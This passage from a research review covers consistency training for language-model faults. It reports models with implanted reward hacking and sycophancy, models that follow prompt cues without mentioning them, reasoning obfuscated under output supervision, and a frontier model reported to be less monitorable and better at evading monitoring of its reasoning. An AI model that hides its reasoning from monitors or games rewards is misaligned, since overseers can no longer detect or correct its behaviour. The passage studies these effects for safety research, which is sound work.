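| Diverse decoding | The answer that a separate ranking model prefers, out of three that the model wrote with different ways of choosing tokens |
| Multi-view consistency | The model's plain answer, if GPT-4o-mini finds that it agrees with the model's step-by-step answer or its answer in a structured data format |
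| Self-refinement | The model's improved version of its own draft |
| Self-rewarding | The model's answer, with the model's own score from 0 to 5 in front of it |
| BCT | The model's predictions on the clean prompt |
| ACT | The model's activations on the clean prompt |

In one example, a Llama-3.1-8B model hacks its reward about 76% of the time. It generates three answers to each of 500 new prompts, and the self-confidence method keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Fine-tuning on those 500 answers produces the final model. No one checks whether the answers are honest solutions.

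### Counting the runs that improved

Africa and Mani report a total of 602 runs, but their results tables contain 682. The total includes 80 runs for BCT and ACT together, while the tables list 80 for each.

Results varied widely between runs. For example, diverse decoding lowered reward hacking by 27.7 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation was 28.6 points and about a fifth of the runs got worse. Because a few extreme runs can dominate such an average, Africa and Mani use the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent as their main measure. They reason that about half of the runs should improve if training had no systematic effect.

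This measure has a weakness when a fault is already very common. If a model agrees with every wrong answer both before and after training, the run counts as not improved, even though the model did not get worse. Africa and Mani don't report how many runs ended in such a tie, so a share well below 50% shows that improvement was rare, but not that most models got worse.

Their significance tests also treat the runs as independent, although the researchers produced the 174 sycophancy runs by applying several methods to each of only 27 faulty models. The p-value for sycophancy, below one in ten billion, therefore overstates the evidence.

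### Results by fault

Only 25% of the sycophancy runs improved, compared with 63% for reward hacking, 72% for emergent misalignment and 50% for spurious correlation. The table shows the average change in percentage points for the five smaller models, with the share of improved runs in brackets. A negative change means the fault became less frequent.

| Method | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation |
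|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | +4.2 (12%) | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +2.2 (28%) |
| Diverse decoding | −1.7 (42%) | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −3.9 (61%) |
| Multi-view consistency | +4.2 (20%) | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +2.5 (36%) |
| Self-refinement | +7.8 (24%) | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +0.1 (48%) |
| Self-rewarding | +6.0 (24%) | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | −2.7 (60%) |
| BCT | +10.0 (35%) | −48.5 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) | −13.2 (70%) |
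| ACT | +18.8 (10%) | −55.2 (100%) | −17.2 (95%) | +9.5 (30%) |

Elsewhere, Africa and Mani report smaller reductions in reward hacking, of 21.5 points for diverse decoding and 9.9 points for self-refinement, with 74% of runs improving. Those figures appear to include the two 70-billion-parameter models, on which reward hacking rose in every run.

Much of the evidence that consistency training reduces reward hacking comes from BCT and ACT. With the other five methods, 58% of the runs on smaller models improved, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

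The large BCT and ACT effects may partly reflect damage to the models. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the average score was 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, compared with about 52% after each of the other methods. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to carry out a reward hack. It could also look more sycophantic, because the judge, GPT-4o, had to label every response as either agreeing with the user or correcting the mistake, even if the response was muddled. The extent of the damage is unclear because the capability tables conflict. A second table, which breaks down the same runs of the other five methods by model, gives averages of only 25% to 42%.

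The way Africa and Mani paired their prompts might explain such damage. In their example for sycophancy, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the cued prompt, the user claims that it is 14 and asks whether that is right. Both losses compare positions at the end of the prompts, but the two prompts end in different words. Depending on how the code defines the overlap, the losses compare either little more than formatting tokens or the model's states at unrelated words. Matching every position had also made training unstable for Irpan and colleagues.

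GPT-4o also judged emergent misalignment. It scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and a score below 30 counted as misaligned. When Africa and Mani moved this cut-off to values between 20 and 40, at least 96% of the 75 runs they rechecked still improved. This rules out the choice of cut-off as the explanation for the improvement, but not errors in the scores. The 75 runs were also unusually favourable, since only 61% of the smaller-model runs improved under the five methods other than BCT and ACT.

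After consistency training, the models complied more with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how far a model complies with such requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and 489 of 494 runs got worse. The main text correctly treats a higher score as more harmful compliance, but a passage in the appendix treats the rise as a gain in safety.

### Choosing the best of several answers

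Africa and Mani first looked for an explanation in the way some methods choose among candidate answers. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is biased. Suppose the model writes k independent answers and the method keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that

- if η(s) never falls as s rises, the kept answer is at least as likely to be biased as a single random answer, and a larger k never lowers that probability
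- if η(s) never rises as s rises, the opposite holds.

This happens because the highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single score. The probability that the kept answer is biased is the average of η at that highest score, so it rises if η increases with the score and falls if η decreases.

For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are biased. A biased answer gets a high score with probability 0.8 and an unbiased one with probability 0.5. Then

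- share of answers with a high score: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62
- biased share among high-scoring answers: 0.32 / 0.62 ≈ 0.516
- biased share among low-scoring answers: 0.08 / 0.38 ≈ 0.211
- chance that at least one of three answers scores high: 1 − 0.38³ ≈ 0.945

The best of three answers is therefore biased with probability 0.945 × 0.516 + 0.055 × 0.211 ≈ 0.50. Fine-tuning on such answers would push the model's share of biased answers from 40% toward 50%. Drawing more candidates would add little, because the biased share can't exceed the 51.6% among high-scoring answers.

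A similar condition applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that sycophancy increases or decreases depending on whether the original model's responses that agree with the user tend to get higher rewards.

When Africa and Mani measured η in their own models, it mostly varied too little with score to explain the results. They sorted candidate answers into ten groups by score and found that the rate of the fault usually differed by less than 10 points between groups. With diverse decoding on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56% across the groups. Even unlimited candidates could raise the rate only to about 56%, a few points above the average.

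They also varied k from 1 to 16 for reward hacking on Llama-3.1-8B. Reward hacking fell by 22.0% with self-rewarding, 17.1% with self-confidence and 14.6% with diverse decoding even at k = 1, where there is nothing to choose from. Larger values of k mostly did no better.

A companion experiment reports a fall of 39.0% from a starting rate of 22.8%, which would be impossible in percentage points. The reductions above therefore appear to be relative to that same rate, which makes the largest about 5 percentage points. In the main runs, diverse decoding with three candidates lowered reward hacking on Llama-3.1-8B by 61.3 points, but here it slightly increased reward hacking at both k = 2 and k = 4. The much lower starting rate, 22.8% instead of about 76%, suggests that the two set-ups differed in some important way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what caused the main results.

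### Training without selection

For a more direct test, Africa and Mani trained models on their own answers with no scoring or selection. The target for each prompt was the one answer the model wrote by taking the most probable token at each step. They ran this control on four of the smaller models with five seeds each.

Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and improved in 70% of runs. Emergent misalignment fell by 0.8 points and improved in 80%. On both faults, the control roughly matched or beat most of the consistency methods. Much of the apparent benefit of those methods therefore seems to come from further fine-tuning on the model's own text, as one would expect if the implanted faults were shallow. However, diverse decoding and BCT reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control did.

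Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points in the control and rose by about 4 points on average across the five methods that generate targets. Africa and Mani conclude that selection and scoring contribute to the rise, but the evidence is thin. Only 30% of the control runs improved, close to the 24% for the five methods. In paired comparisons with the control, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more (p = 0.042), and that difference would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Unlike the control, most of the methods also sample their answers at random.

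The differences between methods don't clearly suggest that selection is the cause either. Sycophancy rose most, among the five, with self-refinement and self-rewarding, which don't choose among competing answers, and it fell slightly with diverse decoding, which does.

Another test used an outside reward model to pick the best of several answers, a method developers often use when training commercial models. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a model judging its own answers.

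Africa and Mani favor distributional shift as the explanation, in which the target answers as a group differ from what the model would normally write. They define the size of the shift as the KL divergence between the targets and the model's own outputs. This divergence doesn't show whether the targets are more or less biased. The shift alone cannot explain why one fault fell and another rose, and they describe a full causal account as an open problem.

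### Base and instruction-tuned models

Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Each figure is an average of 25 runs across the five methods for generating targets. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to RLHF, which they call strongly protective against this problem.

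Most of the overall rise comes from one model, base Llama. Across all five smaller models, the average rise under these methods was 4.2 points. If the rise was 19.8 points for base Llama and −0.2 for its instruction-tuned version, the other three models must have averaged about half a point. Two of those three, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, are also base models, so a lack of instruction tuning doesn't reliably lead to a large rise.

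The two Llama versions may also have started from different levels. Africa and Mani give starting rates for each fault but not for each model. If the instruction-tuned model already agreed with nearly every wrong answer, it would have had little room to get worse.

Even if the difference is real, RLHF may not be the cause, since instruction tuning also includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every released training stage of three open model families and finds that it arises mainly in pre-training and SFT, before preference training. Shapira and colleagues, however, say sycophancy often increases after preference training. Neither result supports relying on RLHF as protection.

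### Stable and brittle faults

Africa and Mani began with the hypothesis that the effect of consistency training depends on the structure of the fault. They expected training for agreement to reinforce a stable fault, which takes the same form across samples and wordings of the question, and to weaken a brittle fault, which varies.

The effect of consistency training on a fault depends less on how common the fault is than on whether it takes a single form. Suppose a model cheats on 76% of its attempts at a task, in five different ways that each account for about 15%, and works honestly on the other 24%. Honest work is then the most common behaviour, so a method that reinforces the most common behaviour will reduce cheating. If all the cheating takes one form, the same method will increase it. This might explain why reward hacking and sycophancy moved in opposite directions although both started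 at about 77%.

To test the idea, Africa and Mani compared the target answers that faulty versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two sets of answers was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks took many forms.

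That comparison fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it directly, because it measures how much two models differ from each other, not how much one model's behaviour varies when the wording or sampling changes. Also, the reward-hacking prompts range from coding to choosing a grader, while the sycophancy prompts are all about greatest common divisors, so the reward hacks might vary more just because their tasks do.

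The results for spurious correlation are also hard to explain. A rule that links ambiance to a good rating seems to be a very stable fault, yet consistency training had no systematic effect on it.

On the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault stable. They didn't measure stability separately at that size, so their hypothesis could have explained either a rise or a fall. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, by an average of 22.2 points. Sycophancy rose by 8.2 points on average, though it fell in four runs. The ten runs for each fault come from five methods applied to two faulty models, each trained with a single seed. These runs show that results from small models may not carry over to large ones, but they don't establish how large models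 behave in general.

### The role of the reference answer

A simpler explanation is that consistency training copies whatever the reference answer contains. If a model shows a fault on 50% of cued prompts and 10% of clean ones, completely successful BCT should lower the cued rate to 10%. If the fault instead appears on 78% of cued prompts and 90% of clean ones, BCT should raise the cued rate to 90%. The adviser whose error grew when training used the wrong target failed in the same way.

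Africa and Mani use this reasoning in a footnote to explain why their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models were mostly not sycophantic on clean prompts. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the clean answers used as targets often were too.

Africa and Mani did not test this explanation, and their example doesn't fit it well because the clean prompt about 56 and 21 contains no opinion. A rise of 18.8 points from a starting rate near 78% would also require the fault to appear in about 96% of the clean answers. That might happen if 20 examples had taught the models to confirm things indiscriminately, but they don't report how often the clean answers were wrong. Damage from the training itself could also have produced the rise.

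*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which Africa also co-wrote, gives better evidence that the reference matters. The researchers fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on harmful examples, with a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) that described the bad behaviour. The models then behaved badly with that prompt and well without it. BCT used the good answers as targets, and misalignment fell to near zero even with the prompt restored. These models had also learned a harmful behaviour, but their answers without the prompt were sound enough to serve as targets.

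Ordinary models follow the same pattern. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports that, across three model families, standard fine-tuning for consistency lowered sycophancy from 15.4% to 11.2%, while consistency training on the model's current responses lowered it to 8.1%.

One of Africa and Mani's experiments complicates this account. They applied consistency training to Llama-3.1-8B models with implanted reward hacking, and replaced half of the self-generated targets with another model's answers. With answers from the original 8B model, before the fault was implanted, the relative fall in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%, as the explanation predicts. With answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The 70B model is stronger and also lacked the implanted fault, but its answers made worse targets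 than the smaller model's own, perhaps because the two were too different. The 19.5% and 24.9% figures both describe training with no targets replaced, so differences of around 5 points mean little, but both changes are too large to be only noise.

Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to test for faults again afterwards. Both steps need some questions with known answers.

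## Models that stop mentioning a cue they still follow

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a principal can read it for signs of bias. If the reasoning includes "the user thinks it's B, and that seems right", the principal knows to check the answer. A reader can therefore use how often a model mentions a cue without knowing the right answers. BCT trains a model to repeat its clean response on the cued prompt, which also trains it to leave such mentions out. In tests on two models, mentions became rarer even among the answers that the cue had apparently changed.

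### Why matching a whole response removes mentions

A clean response can't mention the cue, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. Suppose a user asks which planet is closest to the sun and suggests Venus. Before training, the model might write "The user suggests Venus, but Mercury's orbit is smaller, so B". The BCT target might be "Mercury has the smallest orbit, so B". Both responses give the right answer, but BCT makes only the second more probable. Its loss has one term for every token, so if a response has 200 tokens and the answer is a single letter, 199 of the terms are for the text around the answer.

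A model that stops mentioning a cue may still follow it, because training can remove the mention more thoroughly than the influence. Suppose a cue changes a model's answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model mentions the cue in 24 of those 30 responses. After training, the cue changes 20 answers and the model mentions it in 4 of them. The model is less sycophantic, but the number of changed answers with no mention of the cue has risen from 6 to 16, so someone who relies on the model's reasoning to catch bias would miss more of it.

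Even without consistency training, models often don't mention cues that influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with hints. Among responses that a hint had influenced, the share that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, as scored by a judge model. A second scoring method gave quite different rates for some models, raising Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9% and lowering OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%. The rates therefore depend a lot on what researchers count as an acknowledgement.

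Written reasoning that doesn't mention a cue may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled many responses to the same prompt and estimated the chance that at least one mentions the hint. When the hint came from a professor, that chance rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 samples for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two other models. When the hint was a pattern of black squares or was hidden in metadata, extra samples made little difference. However, a principal usually reads only one response, and if it omits the cue, they won't learn about it from the explanation, whether that explanation is incomplete or false.

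### Measuring influence and mentions together

Gupta and colleagues could not detect this effect in their comparison of consistency methods because their models answered with a single letter. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two open models that reason before answering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was told to reason step by step, while GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, does so by default. They compared BCT with their own method, RMCT, which matches only how often the model follows the cue.

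The training data contained one type of cue, a short argument for a wrong option. The prompt attributed the argument to someone else and asked the model not to be biased by it. The training questions came from LogiQA and HellaSwag, which test logic and common sense. For the test, the researchers added six of the cue types from Chua and colleagues' tests to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The six were the trained cue, a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, an inserted earlier reply, black squares and wrongly labelled examples.

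For each question, the model wrote one response to a prompt with the cue and one to a prompt without it. The switch rate is the share of questions where it chose the cued option only when the cue was present. The verbalisation rate is the share of the cued responses to those questions that contain any text that would make no sense without the cue. If the model switches on 25 of 100 questions and mentions the cue in 15 of those 25 cued responses, the switch rate is 25% and the verbalisation rate is 60%.

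Counting mentions only among switched answers is important because a model that has learned to ignore a cue may also stop mentioning it. A count over all responses would make that improvement look like concealment.

The table shows the direction of each change from the original model. "No clear change" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Llama, BCT | Llama, RMCT | GPT-OSS, BCT | GPT-OSS, RMCT |
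|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate, trained cue | Large fall | Smaller fall | Large fall | Smaller fall |
| Switch rate, average of other cues | Fall | Similar fall | No clear change | Fall |
| Verbalisation rate, trained cue | Fall | No clear change | Fall | Fall |
| Verbalisation rate, average of other cues | Fall | No clear change | Fall | Rise |

BCT reduced mentions of the cue in its training data and also of cues absent from it. Imran and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning alone could be responsible by training a matched control on pairs in which both prompts were clean. The control's verbalisation rate stayed close to the original model's, so the fall came from training on cued prompts with clean responses as targets.

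BCT barely changed GPT-OSS's average switch rate on the other five cues, mainly because the model became more likely to stand by a wrong answer inserted as its own earlier reply. But the model mentioned the cues less often. Chua and colleagues had developed BCT partly to stop cues from influencing answers without being mentioned, but here it made such influence more common among the answers that still switched.

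Accuracy on clean prompts would not have revealed any of this, because all the differences were within the margin of error. Llama's accuracy was 13% originally, 16% after BCT and 18% after RMCT. The figures for GPT-OSS, in the same order, were 11%, 14% and 10%.

### How RMCT rewards a response

RMCT applies reinforcement learning in four steps:

1. The model writes many responses to the cued prompt and to the clean prompt. Imran and colleagues used 128 for each.
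2. A classifier gives each response a value T, which is 1 if the response chooses the cued option and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The average of T on each prompt is the rate of cue-following there, p(cued) or p(clean).
4. Each response to the cued prompt receives the reward below.

reward = −(p(cued) − p(clean)) × (T − p(cued))

Suppose the model chooses the cued option in 40% of its responses to the cued prompt and 5% of its responses to the clean one. Then

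- a response that follows the cue earns −(0.40 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21
- a response that doesn't follow it earns −(0.40 − 0.05) × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14.

Training therefore makes responses that follow the cue less likely. When the rate of cue-following on the cued prompt equals the 5% target, every reward is zero. If the rate dropped to 2%, the signs would reverse, and a response that follows the cue would get a reward of about +0.03.

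The formula has no term for whether a response mentions the user's argument, so a response that discusses the argument and rejects it earns +0.14, the same as one that reaches the same answer without mentioning it. BCT would favour the response that doesn't mention the argument.

RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computing. In the researchers' tuning runs, BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to lower the switch rate significantly, whereas RMCT did so with 64. But RMCT uses two prompts per question and 128 responses per prompt, so the model has to generate 16,384 responses during training.

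The method also doesn't require a clean prompt, because a developer can pull the rates on several prompts toward their average or toward the lowest rate. This might help with the bias from the order of two responses, where no clean prompt exists and BCT barely changed the bias, but Imran and colleagues didn't test such a case. Matching rates also doesn't guarantee sensible answers, since Gemma preferred the letter D after RMCT.

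### Weak points in the case for RMCT

RMCT did not always preserve mentions of the cue. On GPT-OSS, the verbalisation rate for the trained cue fell significantly. In a further experiment that trained on the arguments and the wrongly labelled examples together, RMCT also lowered verbalisation, but by much less than BCT did.

The definition of a mention is also lenient, as Imran and colleagues acknowledge. Any oblique reference counts, even one that a reader would miss without knowing which cue to look for. A response could say "one argument favours B", endorse B for other reasons, and still count as having mentioned the cue. For this reason, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) counts only reasoning that records a decision to act on the cue. RMCT might do less well by that standard, because the results show that it mostly kept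 references to the cue, not that the model admits the cue's influence.

Chance also affects the switch rate. Suppose the cue has no effect on a model, which picks the cued option 20% of the time with or without it. If the model answers each prompt once, there is a 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% chance that it picks that option only with the cue, and so seems to follow it. This noise probably matters here because the test questions are so hard that the models must often have been guessing.

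Chance switches can also distort the verbalisation rate. Suppose the cue causes 20 switches and the model mentions it in 16 of them, while another 16 switches happen by chance and the model mentions the cue in 4 of those. The verbalisation rate is 20/36, or 56%. If training eliminates 15 of the 20 switches caused by the cue, and the model mentions the cue in 4 of the remaining 5, the rate falls to 8/21, or 38%. Yet the model still mentions the cue in 80% of the switches that the cue causes, the same share as before training.

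Accidental switches can't easily explain why BCT lowered the verbalisation rate on the untrained cues. On Llama, BCT and RMCT lowered the average switch rate for those cues by about the same amount, so accidental switches should have diluted both verbalisation rates similarly, but only BCT's fell. On the trained cue, accidental switches are a more plausible explanation for part of BCT's fall and for RMCT's fall on GPT-OSS. Sampling many responses to each test question would help to separate accidental switches from those the cue caused.

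The error bars are probably too narrow. The researchers trained each combination of model and method three times, at different learning rates, and pooled the answers as if they were independent, even though they came from only three trained models that all saw the same questions. RMCT's advantage over BCT on mentions appears in both models and both training mixtures, which makes it more credible than any single comparison, but both models are much weaker than the leading ones.

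### How scoring only the answer can change the reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up. RMCT is designed to reduce this risk by scoring only the answer. That removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but some indirect pressure remains. Imran and colleagues cite *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025), which describes two ways it arises.

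Rewarding a model for answers that look safe may also make its reasoning look safe, for two reasons. First, the same weights produce both, so what the model learns about writing answers may generalise to its reasoning. Second, the reasoning comes before the answer and affects it. If reasoning that looks safe tends to lead to answers that look safe, rewarding those answers also reinforces that reasoning.

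The RMCT example can show the second route. Suppose half of the responses to the cued prompt mention the cue, and 60% of those follow it. Of the half that don't mention it, 20% follow it. The overall rate is 40%, as before, so the rewards are still −0.21 and +0.14. On average,

- a response that mentions the cue earns 0.6 × (−0.21) + 0.4 × 0.14 = −0.07
- a response that doesn't mention it earns 0.2 × (−0.21) + 0.8 × 0.14 = +0.07.

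Training would therefore make mentions rarer, even though the reward doesn't score them. If mentions were more common in responses that reject the cue, the same reward would make them more frequent. This might be why RMCT lowered GPT-OSS's verbalisation rate on the trained cue and raised it on the others, but nobody has tested this. Imran and colleagues do say that their reward can constrain any property closely tied to the one it scores.

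Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to follow a cue without mentioning it when following the cue earns reward. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were usually correct. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, while its rate of mentioning hints stayed low and unstable.

One possible remedy is to reward the model for mentioning cues. Imran and colleagues note that a developer could add such a reward to RMCT, although they didn't try it. The verbalisation rate would then be a training target, and a model could raise it by mentioning every cue, including the ones it ignores. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* offers a way to check for this. Its four modified training methods substantially raised the rate of mentions, and the researchers then altered the hint, either in the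 prompt or in the written reasoning, to see which version the answer depended on. If the answer depends on the version in the reasoning, the mention helped produce the answer.

### OpenAI's rule and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising its models for what they write in their reasoning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders, which are models that score responses for the reward, should not see the step-by-step reasoning of the model being trained. A grader that can read the reasoning may give lower scores when it admits to something, and training would then favour reasoning that admits less.

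Developers can break this rule by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation outside OpenAI, reports that graders had access to the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

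OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as deception. At that time, OpenAI thought that reinforcement learning at the scale it was using did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. But its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

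OpenAI adds that its concern rests largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but a model that reveals less in its reasoning may also receive fewer flags for the same conduct. This matters more if the flags relied heavily on the reasoning.

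The cause of the decrease is unclear. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the design, not necessarily that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI also changed the training data and the grading. Astra's lower monitorability is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's rule on graders failed, or that rewards for answers had reshaped the reasoning.

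The decline continued with the next release. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI had already concluded from the earlier results that it needs ways to audit a model besides reading what the model writes.

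## Gender, race and dialect bias that remained when its measure fell

A similar problem appeared in research on gender and race bias years before BCT. Developers chose one measure of bias, such as how much closer a word lies to "she" than to "he", and reduced it to zero or to chance level. Other tests then recovered much of the same information about gender or race. In a related pattern, many language models write favourably about a group that the prompt names but treat people worse when the prompt only hints at their group.

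Such stereotypes count as biases here if the principal, for example an employer, would not want a person's gender, race or dialect to affect the advice.

### A gender direction in word vectors

Before today's language models, many programs represented each word by a fixed list of numbers, called a word vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. A full set of these vectors is an embedding. Words with related meanings have similar vectors, and the difference between two vectors can represent a relationship. For example, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen".

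In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular word embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each word as 300 numbers. The arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

To measure this bias, they took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. They then computed the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. This is the gender direction, g. Every word vector w has length 1, so its component along g, written w·g, lies between −1 and 1. In its simplest form, their measure is

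direct bias = average of |w·g| over words that should be neutral

For 327 occupations, the direct bias was 0.08. The measure had some validity at this point, because the occupations' positions on the line from "she" to "he" correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is.

They removed the bias in two steps:

1. They subtracted the gender component from each neutral word, leaving w − (w·g)g, and rescaled the result to length 1.
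2. They adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words were equally close to every neutral word, such as "babysit".

The direct bias of the neutral words is then exactly zero. The embedding was as useful as before, scoring 57.0 on a standard analogy benchmark both times. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she–he" analogies from the original embedding to be stereotyped, compared with 6% of those from the new one.

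The crowd workers' judgments are a less independent check than they seem. The program that generates the analogies selects pairs of words whose difference points in the same direction as the difference between "she" and "he". Once the gender component is removed from neutral words, they no longer differ along that direction, so the program can rarely select a pair of them, even if the embedding still contains stereotypes.

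Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how close neutral words are to each other. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They called this indirect bias and measured it by the share of two words' similarity that disappears when the gender component is removed. That share was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". But removing that component also makes this measure zero by definition, so it cannot detect any indirect bias that remains.

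The researchers looked at which occupations were closest to the softball end of the line from "softball" to "football". "Infielder" and "major leaguer" had replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" near the top of the list, but "bookkeeper" was still there. They called the improvement promising but said it was hard to quantify without a known right answer.

### What removing one direction leaves behind

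A small example shows how a stereotype can remain when its measure falls. Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a component of 0.6 along the gender direction and 0.5 along a second direction, which they share with other occupations stereotyped as female. The vector for "captain" has components of −0.6 and −0.5. The rest of each vector is unique to the word and doesn't affect its similarity to the others.

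Removing the gender component of "nurse" leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Rescaling it to length 1 raises the second number from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse", gender direction | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Nurse", shared direction | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Similarity of "nurse" and "captain" | −0.61 | −0.39 |

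The measure of direct bias falls from 0.6 to 0. Yet "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", and a classifier that uses only the second number can sort all three words as before. By the measure of indirect bias, gender would account for only 36% of the original similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" ((0.61 − 0.39)/0.61 ≈ 0.36), although in this example the stereotype accounts for all of it.

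Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this pattern in two real embeddings. One was the edited embedding from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained the other from scratch, with a loss that pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. The loss also pushes gender-neutral words to have no component along the gender direction, so this embedding was trained on the measure itself.

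Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender component in an ordinary embedding, half male and half female. An algorithm sorted them into two clusters without labels. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. The table shows how often each result matched the word's original gender association. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

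| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues, before | After | Zhao and colleagues, ordinary training | With the changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| New classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

A word's neighbours still revealed its stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg correlated the number of male-stereotyped words among each profession's nearest neighbours with the profession's original gender component. The correlation fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 in the first embedding and from 0.820 to 0.792 in the second. It stayed high because removing the gender component changes where a word lies relative to "he" and "she", but most words keep roughly the same distances from each other. In Gonen and Goldberg's view, the gender direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it.

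These tests used the most stereotyped words, so the figures would probably be lower for typical words. Some of the remaining similarity is also legitimate. "Nurse" should be close to "caregiver" because both look after people, just as Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that "mathematician" belongs near "geometry". The results therefore show that gender information survived, but not how much of it would be unfair to use. Gonen and Goldberg worried that a CV-screening program could still learn to favour men from such vectors, but they did not test one.

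Language models have since replaced fixed word vectors with activations that depend on the whole text. Researchers still remove directions from these activations and train new classifiers to check whether the removal worked.

### A new classifier succeeds where the training classifier fails

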